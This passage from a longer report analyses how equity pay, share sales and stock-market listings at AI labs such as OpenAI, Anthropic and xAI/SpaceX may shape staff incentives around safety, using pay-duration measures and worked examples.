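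The quality of research would fall later. In Bernstein's data, the gap between listed and withdrawn companies became statistically significant only from the second year after filing. For a lab that filed in 2026, that would be about 2028, and his full comparison would run to 2031. Outsiders would notice the decline later still, because citations take time to accumulate. Bernstein counted them for three calendar years after the year a patent was approved. AI papers probably collect citations faster than patents, but a lab could release several generations of models before the evidence was clear.

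Counting papers would not reveal the problem, since listed companies produced as many patents as before. *Going Public* (2015), a paper in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, likewise predicts that newly listed firms will introduce more innovations but fewer breakthroughs. A lab would be most likely to lose exploratory work, such as a multi-year attempt to find out whether a model is hiding its aims. Standard pre-release tests are easier to explain to investors and might hold up well, but a lab could not rely on them if a new model were dangerous in a way that nobody had thought to test for.

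Growth could weaken a safety team even if nobody left. Babina and colleagues estimate that completing a listing raised employment by about 70% over three years, compared with staying private. If a safety team grew by that much, people from before the listing would make up less than 60% of it.

A lab may be able to protect its research by committing to it before listing. Carrier Management (2022) describes a study of 207 consumer-goods companies over thirty years, in which about 70% of listings led to a slump in innovation. Companies avoided the slump if they had set priorities for breakthrough products and built the ability to market them before listing. However, these companies may have been better managed to begin with, and new consumer products earn money in a way that safety research often doesn't.

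## Pay duration, a measure of how far ahead a pay package looks

It is hard to compare a lab's pay with the pay at other companies, because each package mixes salary, bonus and grants that vest on different dates. Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2014), in *Duration of Executive Compensation*, reduced each package to a single number, called pay duration. It is the average time until the parts of the package vest, weighted by their value:

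*duration* = (sum of each grant's value × the years until it vests) ÷ (salary + bonus + value of all grants)

Salary and bonus count as zero years, because the executive receives them within the year. A grant that vests all at once after four years counts as four years. A grant that vests in four equal yearly parts counts as 2.5 years, the average of one, two, three and four. Bond investors use a similar average to measure how long they wait for their money.

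### One package on four sets of terms

For example, a researcher with a salary of $0.4 million and a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years has a package worth $4.4 million. The table shows the package's duration under four sets of terms, and how much of the grant she still could not have sold just after the third anniversary.

| Terms | Average wait for the grant, in years | Pay duration, in years | Still unsaleable just after year three |
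|---|---|---|---|
| Vests yearly, saleable at once | (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.5 | 4 × 2.5 ÷ 4.4 = 2.27 | 25% |
| Vests quarterly, saleable at once | (0.25 + 0.5 + … + 4) ÷ 16 = 2.125 | 4 × 2.125 ÷ 4.4 = 1.93 | 25% |
| Saleable only at a listing in year five | 5 | 4 × 5 ÷ 4.4 = 4.55 | 100% |
| Vests yearly, but she must hold shares until two years after the grant | (2 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.75 | 4 × 2.75 ÷ 4.4 = 2.5 | 25% |

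The listing case uses the time until she can sell her shares, rather than the time until they vest. Gopalan and colleagues use only vesting time and assume that executives can sell as soon as their shares vest. That assumption is reasonable for listed companies, but at a private lab their measure would give a pay duration of 2.27 years for someone who has to wait five years for any cash.

The last column matters more for safety than the duration does. In the earlier $10 million example, the safety measure paid off for the employee only if she still held at least 40% of her shares in year three, when an accident might happen. If this researcher sells whenever she can, she holds that much only in the listing case. The two-year holding rule raises her pay duration by almost three months but leaves her no more exposed in year three, because it delays the sale of only the first year's shares.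 A rule requiring her to hold everything for four years would leave the whole grant exposed, with a duration of 16 ÷ 4.4, or 3.64 years.

### How long executives wait

*The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation*, a 2012 draft of the study, covers the highest-paid executives of large US companies from 2006 to 2009. Most of their grants vested over three to five years. The average pay duration was 1.44 years for chief executives and 1.22 years for all the executives together. *The Risk of Rewards*, by FCLTGlobal, a non-profit that promotes long-term investing, reports a pay duration of 1.7 years for chief executives in a worldwide index of listed companies.

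The researcher's pay duration is longer than a typical chief executive's under all four sets of terms, mostly because shares make up 91% of her pay. But executives' pay duration may itself be too short. Gopalan said in Olin Business School's *Establishing an Executive Pay Duration Measure* that typical company projects last five to ten years, much longer than the vesting periods.

Companies seem to match pay duration to the length of their projects to some extent. Pay duration was longer in industries with long-lived projects, such as defence and utilities, and at companies that spent more on research. The difference in research spending was modest, though, at 2.5% of assets for companies whose executives had above-median pay duration and 2.2% for the rest.

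Riskier companies paid over shorter periods, and the draft offers a model to explain why. A chief executive chooses between a quick project and a slow one, and also decides how risky to make the slow one. If all her pay depends on the long run, she picks the slow project but makes it safer than shareholders want, because she dislikes risk more than they do. If all her pay depends on the short run, she puts everything into the quick project. The best contract for shareholders therefore mixes short-run and long-run pay.

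The excess caution might benefit the public. A lab chief paid entirely for long-run results might turn down a risky training run that her shareholders would have liked. But in the model, as in the studies of contract length, risk means only variation in profits and does not include harm to outsiders.

### Shorter pay and flattering accounts

Gopalan and colleagues tested whether pay duration affects behaviour by looking at abnormal accruals, the profits a company books before the cash arrives, beyond what similar companies book. These make this year's profit look better at the expense of later years. When a chief executive's pay duration was about a year longer, the accruals that raised profit were about 8% smaller, after allowing for differences in size, growth, debt and risk.

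Before those adjustments, the result was the opposite: companies with longer pay duration had higher abnormal accruals. The finding therefore depends on making the right adjustments. When the researchers predicted each chief executive's pay duration from that of other chief executives in the same city and from movements in the whole stock market, the effect became larger. This method works only if neither factor affects the accounts except through pay duration, but neighbouring companies might, for example, share accountants.

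The link between short pay duration and flattering accounts appeared only in companies that had listed more recently, in those whose shares were harder to trade, and in those whose outside directors owned few shares. A newly listed lab would belong to the first group. But in the study of vesting and investment, older companies cut investment more, so neither result is a firm guide to how a young lab would behave.

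### When shareholders vote for longer-term pay

Boards choose how to pay their executives, so a cautious board might both choose longer-term pay and keep honest accounts. Shareholder votes provide a better test. *Does a long-term orientation create value?*, by Flammer and Bansal, examines 808 votes from 1997 to 2012 on shareholder proposals to pay executives more in restricted shares, restricted options or long-term bonus plans.

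Most of the proposals failed by wide margins, but 65 finished within five percentage points of the threshold. A company where 50.1% of votes favoured the proposal should be much like one where 49.9% did, so later differences between them probably come from the vote's result. Flammer and Bansal found no significant differences before the vote between companies where proposals narrowly passed and those where they narrowly failed.

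On the day of the vote, the shares of companies that narrowly passed a proposal did 1.14% better than those of companies that narrowly rejected one. Operating profit changed little at first, but was higher by 0.9% of assets two to four years later. R&D spending, which averaged 3.9% of assets before the votes, rose by about 0.4% of assets. The companies also filed more patents, including more that others cited very often and more that others hardly cited. More of their patents drew on technology that was new to the company.

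Flammer and Bansal also found that companies' ratings for their treatment of employees and the environment improved after a proposal passed. The ratings for treatment of customers and society at large rose too little to distinguish from no change. Those two ratings come closest to what matters in AI safety, so the study is stronger evidence that longer-term pay would increase research at a lab than that it would protect outsiders.

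The votes were not binding, and Flammer and Bansal could not see which boards carried them out, although long-term pay did rise afterwards. Investors may have welcomed the result partly because it showed that shareholders could influence the board. The companies in the study were on average more than seven times as large as other listed companies, and their shareholders were active enough to put proposals to a vote. Founders who hold most of a company's votes could outvote such a proposal.

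FCLTGlobal calls the long-term effect of performance-linked pay "rooted in theory rather than evidence". That description is too strong for large listed companies, given these votes, but it is fair for AI labs.

### What the number leaves out

Pay duration covers only one year's package, not the shares the researcher already owns. Suppose she also holds $6 million of vested shares that she has chosen not to sell. Her pay duration is the same, but if the share price halves, she loses $5 million instead of the $2 million she would have lost on the new grant alone.

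Gopalan and colleagues tried an alternative measure that covers all of an executive's shares and options, weighted by how much each gains when the share price rises. It counts vested shares as zero years because the executive could sell them immediately. The researcher's figure would fall from 2.5 years for the grant alone to 1 year with the kept shares included. Chief executives averaged 0.46 years on this measure, compared with 0.61 for all executives, because they held so much vested equity. Whether they have short horizons depends on whether they plan to sell, which neither measure captures. The link with research spending reversed on the alternative measure, and companies with longer durations had lower R&D.

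**Refresher grants.** Companies often give further grants to staff who stay. If the researcher receives another $4 million on the same terms every January, from the fourth year she has $10 million unvested after each new grant. Of that, $4 million vests after one year, $3 million after two, $2 million after three and $1 million after four. The average wait is 2 years, shorter than the 2.5 years for her first grant, but she would lose two and a half times as much if she were dismissed.

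**The option to leave.** The formula assumes that she stays until everything vests. If she leaves after the first year, she receives $0.4 million in salary and $1 million in shares, and her pay duration is 1 ÷ 1.4, or 0.71 years. If the lab is private and she keeps those shares until it lists in year five, her pay duration is 5 ÷ 1.4, or 3.57 years. A company can calculate the duration of the package it offers, but it can't measure how long each person plans to stay.

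Pay duration may also affect whether executives leave. *The Role of Deferred Pay in Retaining Managerial Talent* (Gopalan, Huang and Maharjan, 2014) found that executives with longer pay duration were less likely to leave voluntarily.

**Price swings.** The formula values shares on the day of the grant. If the researcher's grant tripled in value soon afterwards, her pay duration at the new price would rise only from 2.27 to 2.42 years, but the amount she had at stake would rise from $4 million to $12 million. If the grant halved in value, her pay duration would fall to 2.08 years. Pay duration therefore shows how long she waits for her pay but almost nothing about how much she could lose.

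The formula treats a year's wait as the same for everyone, however impatient they are. FCLTGlobal's *The CEO Shareholder*, a guide to using the measure, points out that chief executives often discount the future at a different rate from their companies. A researcher who expects AI to transform the economy within five years might give little weight to any payment after that.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

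Three developers of advanced AI already pay their staff in listed shares. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta have been listed for many years, so their staff can sell shares almost as soon as they vest, except when company rules forbid trading. The third, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, merged into his rocket company, SpaceX, which listed in June 2026.

SpaceX moved a vesting date for staff from May to April, before the listing. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026) reported that the company expected this to ease staff worries about how much stock they could sell. It then released insiders' shares in stages:

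- On 6 August, after the first quarterly results, insiders could sell up to 20% of their eligible shares, according to Mint's *SpaceX's lockup expiry tomorrow could trigger record insider selling* (2026).
- They could have sold another 10% if the shares had traded at least 30% above the listing price on five of the ten trading days before those results. The shares did not reach that level.
- Another 7% was to follow on each of five dates between 70 and 135 days after the listing, then 28% after later results and the rest after 180 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SpaceX to allow early share resale before usual six-month lock-up* (2026).

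Musk himself could not sell for a year, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk can't sell SpaceX stock for year* (2026).

The lock-up hardly affects the pay duration of new grants. If SpaceX had given the researcher her $4 million on the day of the listing, with yearly vesting, the lock-up would have ended before her first shares vested. Her pay duration would be 2.27 years, the same as for an identical grant at Google or Meta. For an xAI employee who had expected to wait five years for a listing, the listing would be like a cut in pay duration from 4.55 years to 2.27.

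The 30% condition rewarded insiders if the shares, listed at $135, traded at $175.50 or more during one particular fortnight. Pay duration cannot capture such a condition, which could tempt a company to time its good news.

Just before insiders could first sell shares on 6 August, SpaceX reported that its capital spending had risen sixfold, to $18.4 billion in the quarter, mostly for AI. The shares fell almost 14% the next day, 5 August, to $108.27, according to Scripps News' *More than 900 million SpaceX shares unlock today. Here's what to know*. This does not fit the simplest version of the horizon problem, because a company that cared mainly about the price on 6 August would have tried to spend less. But the fall also reflected expected sales by insiders, and Musk, who could not sell for months, had less reason than his staff to care about that week's price. Spending on AI data centres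 is also a long-term investment in growth, so it is weak evidence of how SpaceX treats safety.

### Why the comparison says little about safety

If paying employees in shares they can sell immediately made companies careless about safety, Google, Meta and SpaceX should focus visibly more on the short term than private labs whose employees wait a long time for cash. Nobody seems to have tested this systematically, and even a careful comparison would be hard to interpret.

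There are only a handful of frontier labs, and they differ in much more than pay. Google and Meta have large advertising profits, so they can delay a model without running short of money. A private lab that must raise billions from investors every year may be under more pressure to release quickly, even if its staff cannot sell any shares. Google and Meta might therefore look more careful than private labs even if saleable shares do harm.

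The value of shares in a large group also depends on businesses other than AI models. PitchBook's *SpaceX Update* (2026) forecast revenue of $37.5 billion for 2026, including $14.5 billion from connectivity, $5 billion from space and $16.3 billion from AI infrastructure, the last helped by deals to supply computing power to Anthropic and Google. An xAI researcher's shares could therefore rise because a competitor needed more computing power, however xAI's own models performed.

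If AI models account for a fifth of a group's value, delaying a release costs its shareholders a fifth as much, in percentage terms, as it would cost shareholders of a company that sells only AI models. The percentage loss from an accident that damaged only the AI business would also be a fifth as large. The date on which staff can sell their shares would therefore influence them in the same direction, but only a fifth as strongly. If an accident would also drive customers away from the group's other products, its staff would have more reason to be careful than staff at a specialist lab.

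Staff pay may also matter less than who makes the decisions. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, so the decision to release a model there may depend on his view of the long run, even if every engineer sells their shares each quarter. A comparison of companies would have to rely on published policies and test reports, which might not reveal a cut in testing.

Following one lab through a stock market listing would be more informative than comparing different companies, because its products, leaders and safety policies would stay largely the same while its staff became free to sell their shares. SpaceX is a poor case for this because xAI's merger and the listing came close together and changed management and funding as well as pay.

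## OpenAI's equity terms and employee share sales

OpenAI is not publicly traded, but its current and former staff have sold about $15 billion of equity since late 2024. In October 2025 the company removed the cap on that equity's returns. Until 2024, its exit papers let it cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to agree not to criticize it.

### Profit units with a ceiling

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) called the arm a "capped-profit" company. Investors and staff could earn a return up to a ceiling, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in. OpenAI negotiated each ceiling separately and expected later ones to be lower.

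According to Sherwood News, staff received PPUs (claims on future profits) that vested at 25% a year. Aspiriant notes that holders did not have to buy anything to realise the units' value. An employee with PPUs could therefore resign without having to raise the $200,000 that Hanna needed for her options.

It is unclear how high the ceiling was for staff. The pay-data site Levels.fyi put it at ten times the value of the original grant, so a $2 million grant could pay at most $20 million. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post about the investors' terms, notes that by 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the ceiling as in "single digits now", apparently for new investments. It also cites press reports that the ceiling would rise by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it in under four years. The post reaches no conclusion on how staff equity fitted in.

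The order of payment is also uncertain. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft would take nearly half of OpenAI's returns until it had recovered its investment up to a set ceiling. Fortune (2024) wrote that Microsoft had "first dibs" over other investors, whereas Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* puts the earliest investors and employees ahead of Microsoft. The order would matter most if OpenAI did only moderately well. Suppose it had $20 billion to pay out and owed staff and early investors $15 billion. They would get the full $15 billion if they were paid first, but at most $10 billion if Microsoft took half.

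In practice, staff got cash through tender offers, so the amount depended on whether OpenAI arranged a sale and what buyers would pay.

### How a ceiling changes the reward for risk

Consider an employee whose PPUs were worth $1 million when OpenAI granted them, with a ceiling of ten times that amount. The table assumes that the units rise in line with the company's value until they reach the ceiling. (Real buyers would also allow for the chance that the company's value might later fall.)

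| Growth in the company's value since the grant | Value of her units | Her gain if the company's value rises 5% | Her loss if it halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | $4 million | $200,000 | $2 million |
| 12 times | $10 million | $0 | $4 million |
| 40 times | $10 million | $0 | $0 |

Just above the ceiling, she could lose a lot from an accident but would gain nothing from moving faster. At 40 times, she has no financial interest either way, like the employee in the extinction example who had already sold everything. With no ceiling, she would gain $2 million from the 5% rise and lose $20 million if the company's value halved.

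A ceiling also makes big gambles less attractive. Suppose a careful plan would certainly make her units worth ten times the grant, while a reckless one has an even chance of making them worth 30 times the grant or nothing. Without a ceiling, the reckless plan pays 15 times the grant on average, so she might prefer it. With a ceiling of ten times the grant, it pays only five times on average.

Under the 2019 terms, all investors and employees also signed an agreement that OpenAI's duty to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of board members could hold a stake. Those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts to them. These board rules did not cover employees' conflicts of interest, such as those of a manager with $10 million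 in units who was deciding how long to test a model.

### Ordinary shares without a ceiling

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm had become a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh its stated mission and other people's interests alongside those of shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. All stockholders now share in any rise in value in proportion to their holdings, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* confirms that the profit caps are gone. Earlier that year, OpenAI had argued that the capped structure made sense when it looked as though one AI developer might dominate.

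Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI, the Foundation 26%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%, according to The Daily Upside. OpenAI valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, which implies a total value of about $500 billion for the company.

The change matters most if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz discusses a scenario in which the company is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that value and the nonprofit nearly all the rest. Under the new terms, the Foundation's 26% would be worth about $8 trillion.

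An employee with $10 million of shares at the $500 billion valuation would have about $618 million in that scenario if OpenAI issued no new shares. A tenfold ceiling would have limited her to $100 million. Suppose she is 40 and has no other wealth. By the method of the extinction example, Jones's logarithmic function implies that she would accept up to a 15% chance of death to have $618 million instead of $100 million. The bounded function implies a limit of 0.2%. Removing the ceiling therefore strongly encourages risk-taking only among people who would still greatly value several hundred million dollars more.

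Removing the ceiling also gave some staff more to lose. An employee whose stake was far above it, as in the last row of the table, would have lost nothing if an accident had halved OpenAI's value, but as an ordinary shareholder she would lose half the value of her holding. Some of the oldest stakes were probably that far above the ceiling, since The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that shares bought seven years earlier had risen more than a hundredfold.

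### Six share sales

OpenAI has arranged sales of staff equity since at least 2021, when a sale valued the company at about $14 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal. The Information reported a 2023 sale of profit units at a valuation of about $27 billion, and another at $86 billion. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) is the main source for the terms of the late 2024 sale. Mint, drawing on Bloomberg and CNBC, reports the size and valuation of the two most recent sales.

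| Date | Size | Valuation of OpenAI | Buyer | Who could sell, and limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not reported | About $14 billion | Investors | Not reported |
| Early 2023 | Not reported | About $27 billion | Investors | Some staff; limit not reported |
| Winter 2023–24 | Not reported | $86 billion | Investors | Staff, later also former staff; limit not reported |
| Late 2024 | About $1.5 billion | $157 billion ($210 a share) | SoftBank | Units granted over two years earlier; $10 million, but only $2 million assured to former staff |
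| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors | Current and former staff who had held shares for two years; $30 million |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI itself | Current and former staff; limit not reported |

More than 600 people sold OpenAI shares in October 2025, and about 75 of them sold the $30 million maximum. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, while the others averaged at most about $8 million each. OpenAI had raised the limit from $10 million at the request of investors, according to The Decoder's account of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. So investors' demand for shares changed one of the main limits on how fast staff could cash out.

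The limit caps how much of her wealth a large holder can move out of the company at once. In the earlier break-even example, an employee had to keep at least 40% of her shares to have a financial reason to support the safety measure. Under a $10 million limit, anyone with more than about $17 million of vested shares would still hold more than 40% of them after selling the maximum. Under a $30 million limit, that would be true only of people with more than $50 million. Tripling the limit therefore mattered most to people with between $17 million and $50 million, who could now fall below 40% in a single sale. An employee with $40 million could now keep as little as a quarter of her shares after one sale, down from three quarters.

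Rapid growth can soon restore the dollar value of an employee's stake after a sale. Suppose an employee had $60 million of shares in October 2025 and sold half. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before adding new money early in 2026, and at $1.25 trillion that November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Her remaining shares would then have been worth roughly $64 million (ignoring new shares issued to staff), more than before the sale. If an accident then halved the share price, she would lose about as many dollars as she would have before the sale, but a much smaller part of her wealth, because she would also have $30 million in cash.

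In the August 2026 sale, OpenAI bought the shares itself instead of finding outside investors. Preparations began after the March funding round, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), and the price was the same as in that round. An outside buyer has a reason to look for hidden problems before paying. OpenAI's managers already know at least as much as their staff about how well the company has tested its models, and many of them own shares too, so they have less reason to lower the price for a problem that outsiders have not noticed.

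So far, people who sold seem to have done worse than those who kept their shares. The $7 billion of shares sold would have been worth about $10 billion at the November valuation.

### Silence in exchange for vested equity

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested, which for most of them was probably worth far more than their savings. Those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. Later that month OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

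OpenAI never cancelled anyone's units, but that is weak evidence that the clause was harmless, since a threat that works does not have to be carried out. Nobody can count the criticisms that former staff withheld because of it. The clause also weakens the argument that wealth makes people outspoken, at least when they cannot yet spend that wealth. A researcher with $5 million in vested units and little cash risked losing the units by speaking up about a safety problem after leaving.

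OpenAI's promise not to cancel units did not settle whether former staff could sell them. In its exit papers, OpenAI had also warned departing staff that they could not take part in future tender offers if they did not sign. Separate rules made it harder for former staff to sell and penalised those who had joined competitors, according to Goldman. She cites a CNBC report that in June 2024 OpenAI told employees it had changed its policies so that current and former staff could take part equally in tender offers.

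In the sale that December, OpenAI still favored current employees over former ones. If people offered more shares than SoftBank wanted, OpenAI would give current employees priority and let each sell up to $10 million, but it assured former employees of only $2 million each. This could have happened, because people could sell shares worth $2 billion and SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion. However, former staff at competitors could now take part. Goldman notes that three Anthropic leaders who had left OpenAI in 2021 seemed to qualify, if they still owned shares.

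### Who decides whether someone can sell

Both hypotheses about early cash concern when staff get their money, but at a private company it also matters who can stop them from getting it.

Suppose Hanna works at the lab with yearly tender offers and resigns in December 2024, a month before the first one, to criticise a release in public. She has 17,500 vested units, worth $525,000 before tax at $30 each, but has received no cash from them. If the lab treats former staff the same as current staff, she can sell half of her units in January. If it can exclude anyone it likes, it can punish her by shutting her out of every yearly sale, and she may get nothing until the company goes public, which might be years away.

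At a lab that holds no tender offers but is sure to go public in 2028, she would wait longer to sell her shares. But if everyone with vested shares could sell them after the listing, criticising the lab would not change what she received. She might feel freer to speak there than at the lab that lets her sell earlier but sets the terms.

The lab's power over her shrinks with each sale, because it can't withhold money it has already paid. If she resigns in February 2026 instead, she has already received $420,000 after tax and still holds 10,000 vested units, worth $400,000 before tax. Excluding her would still hurt, but she could afford it more easily. Per-person sale limits and minimum holding periods therefore have opposite effects on safety. They keep staff exposed to the consequences of their decisions, but also dependent on the company's goodwill.

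The end of OpenAI's vesting cliff in December 2025, which Walker reported, reduced this dependence a little. A recruit with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would now keep $500,000 if OpenAI dismissed her after six months, instead of nothing. If she joined that December, she would still have to wait until December 2027 to sell it, under the two-year rule from October 2025.

These powers are weaker if staff can find their own buyers, as some private-company employees do. But 金融界 describes company-run offers as the main way for staff to turn equity into cash before a listing. A former employee who expects to depend on the next offer has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, even if current rules promise equal treatment, because OpenAI could change the rules again.

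### A listing with no date

A listing would end most of this control, since any shareholder could sell on the open market without OpenAI's help after the lock-up. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026. It said it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while" because some of its plans were likely to be easier as a private company (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*).

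The expected date has since moved several times:

- Late in June, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that OpenAI was considering a delay while Altman held out for a $1 trillion valuation. According to research by PitchBook that Mint cites, Altman leaned towards listing in September 2026 at that price, while Sarah Friar, the finance chief, preferred 2027.
- On 19 August Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026).
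- In September Altman called a 2026 listing "ill-advised", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*.
- Early in November Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.
- In the week of Anthropic's listing later that month, Altman said that OpenAI would go public eventually but gave no date.

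Private investors have reduced the urgency. By 6 November OpenAI had received about $11 billion of a round that could reach $20 billion, at a valuation above the $1 trillion that Altman reportedly wanted. Nairametrics reports that the company first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and lowered its target amid doubts about whether spending on AI infrastructure could last.

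Staff who kept their shares in August 2026 hoping for a better price at a listing could not sell them on the market until mid-2028 if OpenAI listed at the end of 2027 with a traditional 180-day lock-up. OpenAI might hold another tender offer before then, but it would decide the timing, the price and who could sell.

The moving date also makes it hard to say when staff are under most pressure. In the $10 million example, the financial reason to skip a safety measure was strongest in the months before a planned sale. OpenAI staff could sell shares in late 2024, October 2025 and August 2026, so anyone who expected this pattern to continue was never much more than a year from a sale. An outsider looking for hurried releases before share sales would therefore have few periods without an approaching sale to compare them with.

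## Anthropic's equity terms, employee share sales and stock-market listing

Before Anthropic listed in November 2026, it had bought back shares or arranged staff sales worth billions of dollars in total, but less than OpenAI had, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. But on the first day of trading, Anthropic's staff, former staff and directors were free to sell about $30 billion of shares, twice what OpenAI's staff had sold since late 2024.

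### The 2025 buyback

In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy shares from current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years, at a company valuation of $61.5 billion. Each person could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The buyback was worth several hundred million dollars.

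The $2 million cap affected anyone with more than $10 million in shares. Someone with $50 million could sell only 4% of them. Every employee kept at least 80% of their shares. The employee in the earlier $10 million example needed to keep only 40% to have a financial reason to support the safety measure. The buyback therefore gave staff some cash but left their incentives mostly unchanged, unless they expected to sell much more before an accident could happen.

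### The 2026 tender offer

Between February and April 2026, Anthropic ran a tender offer at a valuation of $350 billion, and staff sold fewer shares than investors wanted to buy. This looks like evidence against the worry that lab staff will cash out as soon as they can, though its strength depends on why Anthropic's staff kept their shares.

Belief in Anthropic's mission may explain why staff keep their shares, but keeping them does little for the mission. When an outside investor buys an employee's shares, the company neither gains nor loses money, and the founders hold a majority of the general shareholder vote whether or not staff sell. Staff who believe in the mission may also expect the company to do well, which gives them a financial reason to hold.

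Staff had grounds to expect a higher price. Anthropic's valuation had been below $20 billion two years earlier. It reached $965 billion in May, according to Asianet Newsable, and about $1.5 trillion at the listing. Before dilution from shares issued to new investors, $1 million of shares that an employee kept in April would have been worth roughly $2.8 million in May and $4.3 million in November.

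Tax could also have discouraged some employees from selling. RSUs are taxed when they pay out, so waiting for the listing would only have delayed the tax by a few months. An employee who had recently exercised stock options had more to gain from waiting, because the US taxes profits on shares at a lower rate once the owner has held them for over a year. Suppose she would pay 40% tax if she sold in April and 25% if she sold in October. On a gain of $1 million, waiting would save her $150,000, and she would come out ahead unless the price fell by more than a fifth.

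Anthropic's charitable match was another reason to wait. For each share an employee gives away, the company donates up to three more. An employee who sold $1 million of shares and paid 40% tax would have about $600,000 to give to charity. If she gave the shares directly and qualified for the full match, the charity would receive $4 million. Staff may also have faced limits on how much they could sell, as they had in 2025.

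Most of these reasons are compatible with a short horizon. An employee who kept her shares in April to sell at an autumn listing was looking about six months ahead, whereas the accident in the $10 million example would happen after three years. The shortfall in sales is better evidence about the near future. Staff who knew of a hidden problem that would soon lower the price would have hurried to sell, so probably few of them expected one. The shortfall is weak evidence about dangers that nobody at the company had found yet.

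Staff who passed up the tender offer could not lawfully sell their shares elsewhere without the company's consent. In May 2026 Anthropic warned that any share transfer its board had not approved was void, and it named eight trading platforms, including Hiive and Forge, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Until the listing, Anthropic therefore had the same kind of control over its staff's access to cash from their shares that OpenAI has.

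Sales after the listing should help show why staff kept their shares. Those waiting for a better price or lower tax would sell during 2027, while those with a long view would still hold most of their shares in 2029. But ordinary employees don't have to publish their sales, so outsiders could make the comparison only if Anthropic released totals.

### When staff may sell after the listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. Existing holders sold 23.6 million shares, worth just under $2 billion, and the company issued the rest of the 980 million in the offering (Anthropic, 2026). Other holders can sell only as the lock-up releases their shares.

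News reports seem to conflict on Anthropic's lock-up. Boston 25 News' *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering* gives 180 days for most holders and 365 for the founders and certain other shareholders. Mint reports that staff could sell 10% on the first day and another 35% after the first results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists share releases in December, January and February.

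All three describe parts of the same schedule. The table combines MarketWatch's figures from the final prospectus, which run up to the annual results, with Financial Express's figures for later releases, which come from the preliminary prospectus. The last column is partly inferred.

| When the lock-up releases shares | Most that can become saleable | Whose shares |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | Staff, former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than founders |
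| 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February | 1.3 billion | Investors with less than 0.5% of the company |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion | Probably the next 35% of staff holdings, and some investors' shares |
| Five dates in the ten weeks after those results | 2.4 billion | Mixed or unclear |
| After the first-quarter results, or on 17 May 2027 if that is earlier | 3 billion | Probably the rest of staff holdings, some founders' shares and others |
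| Four dates in the eleven weeks after the first-quarter results | 1.8 billion | Mixed or unclear |
| Six dates after the second-quarter results | 3.1 billion | Mixed or unclear |
| After the third-quarter results, or on 18 November 2027 if that is earlier | 1.9 billion | Founders' remaining shares and those of some large investors |

The releases in the table add up to about 15.5 billion shares, which matches MarketWatch's total for the lock-up agreements, so no large release is missing or counted twice.

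The December to February releases are the easiest to misread, because MarketWatch discusses them together with the shares that staff could sell on the first day. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* says these releases are for small investors. The filings support this, since some of the shares are Class N shares, which are held mainly by business partners, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

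The share counts also suggest that the staff's 35% will be released after the annual results, the first results Anthropic will publish as a listed company. If 315 million shares are 10% of that group's holdings, the total is about 3.15 billion. A further 35% would be 1.1 billion, which fits within the 1.7 billion released at that point. The remaining 55%, or 1.7 billion, would fit within the spring release. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* likewise says that many staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

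For most holders, the lock-up lasts at most 180 days, but some shares are released earlier. Gulf News estimates that about 22% of locked-up shares could be free by early May, but it seems to count only releases up to the annual results. If those results come in January or February, the five releases after them bring the total to about 37%.

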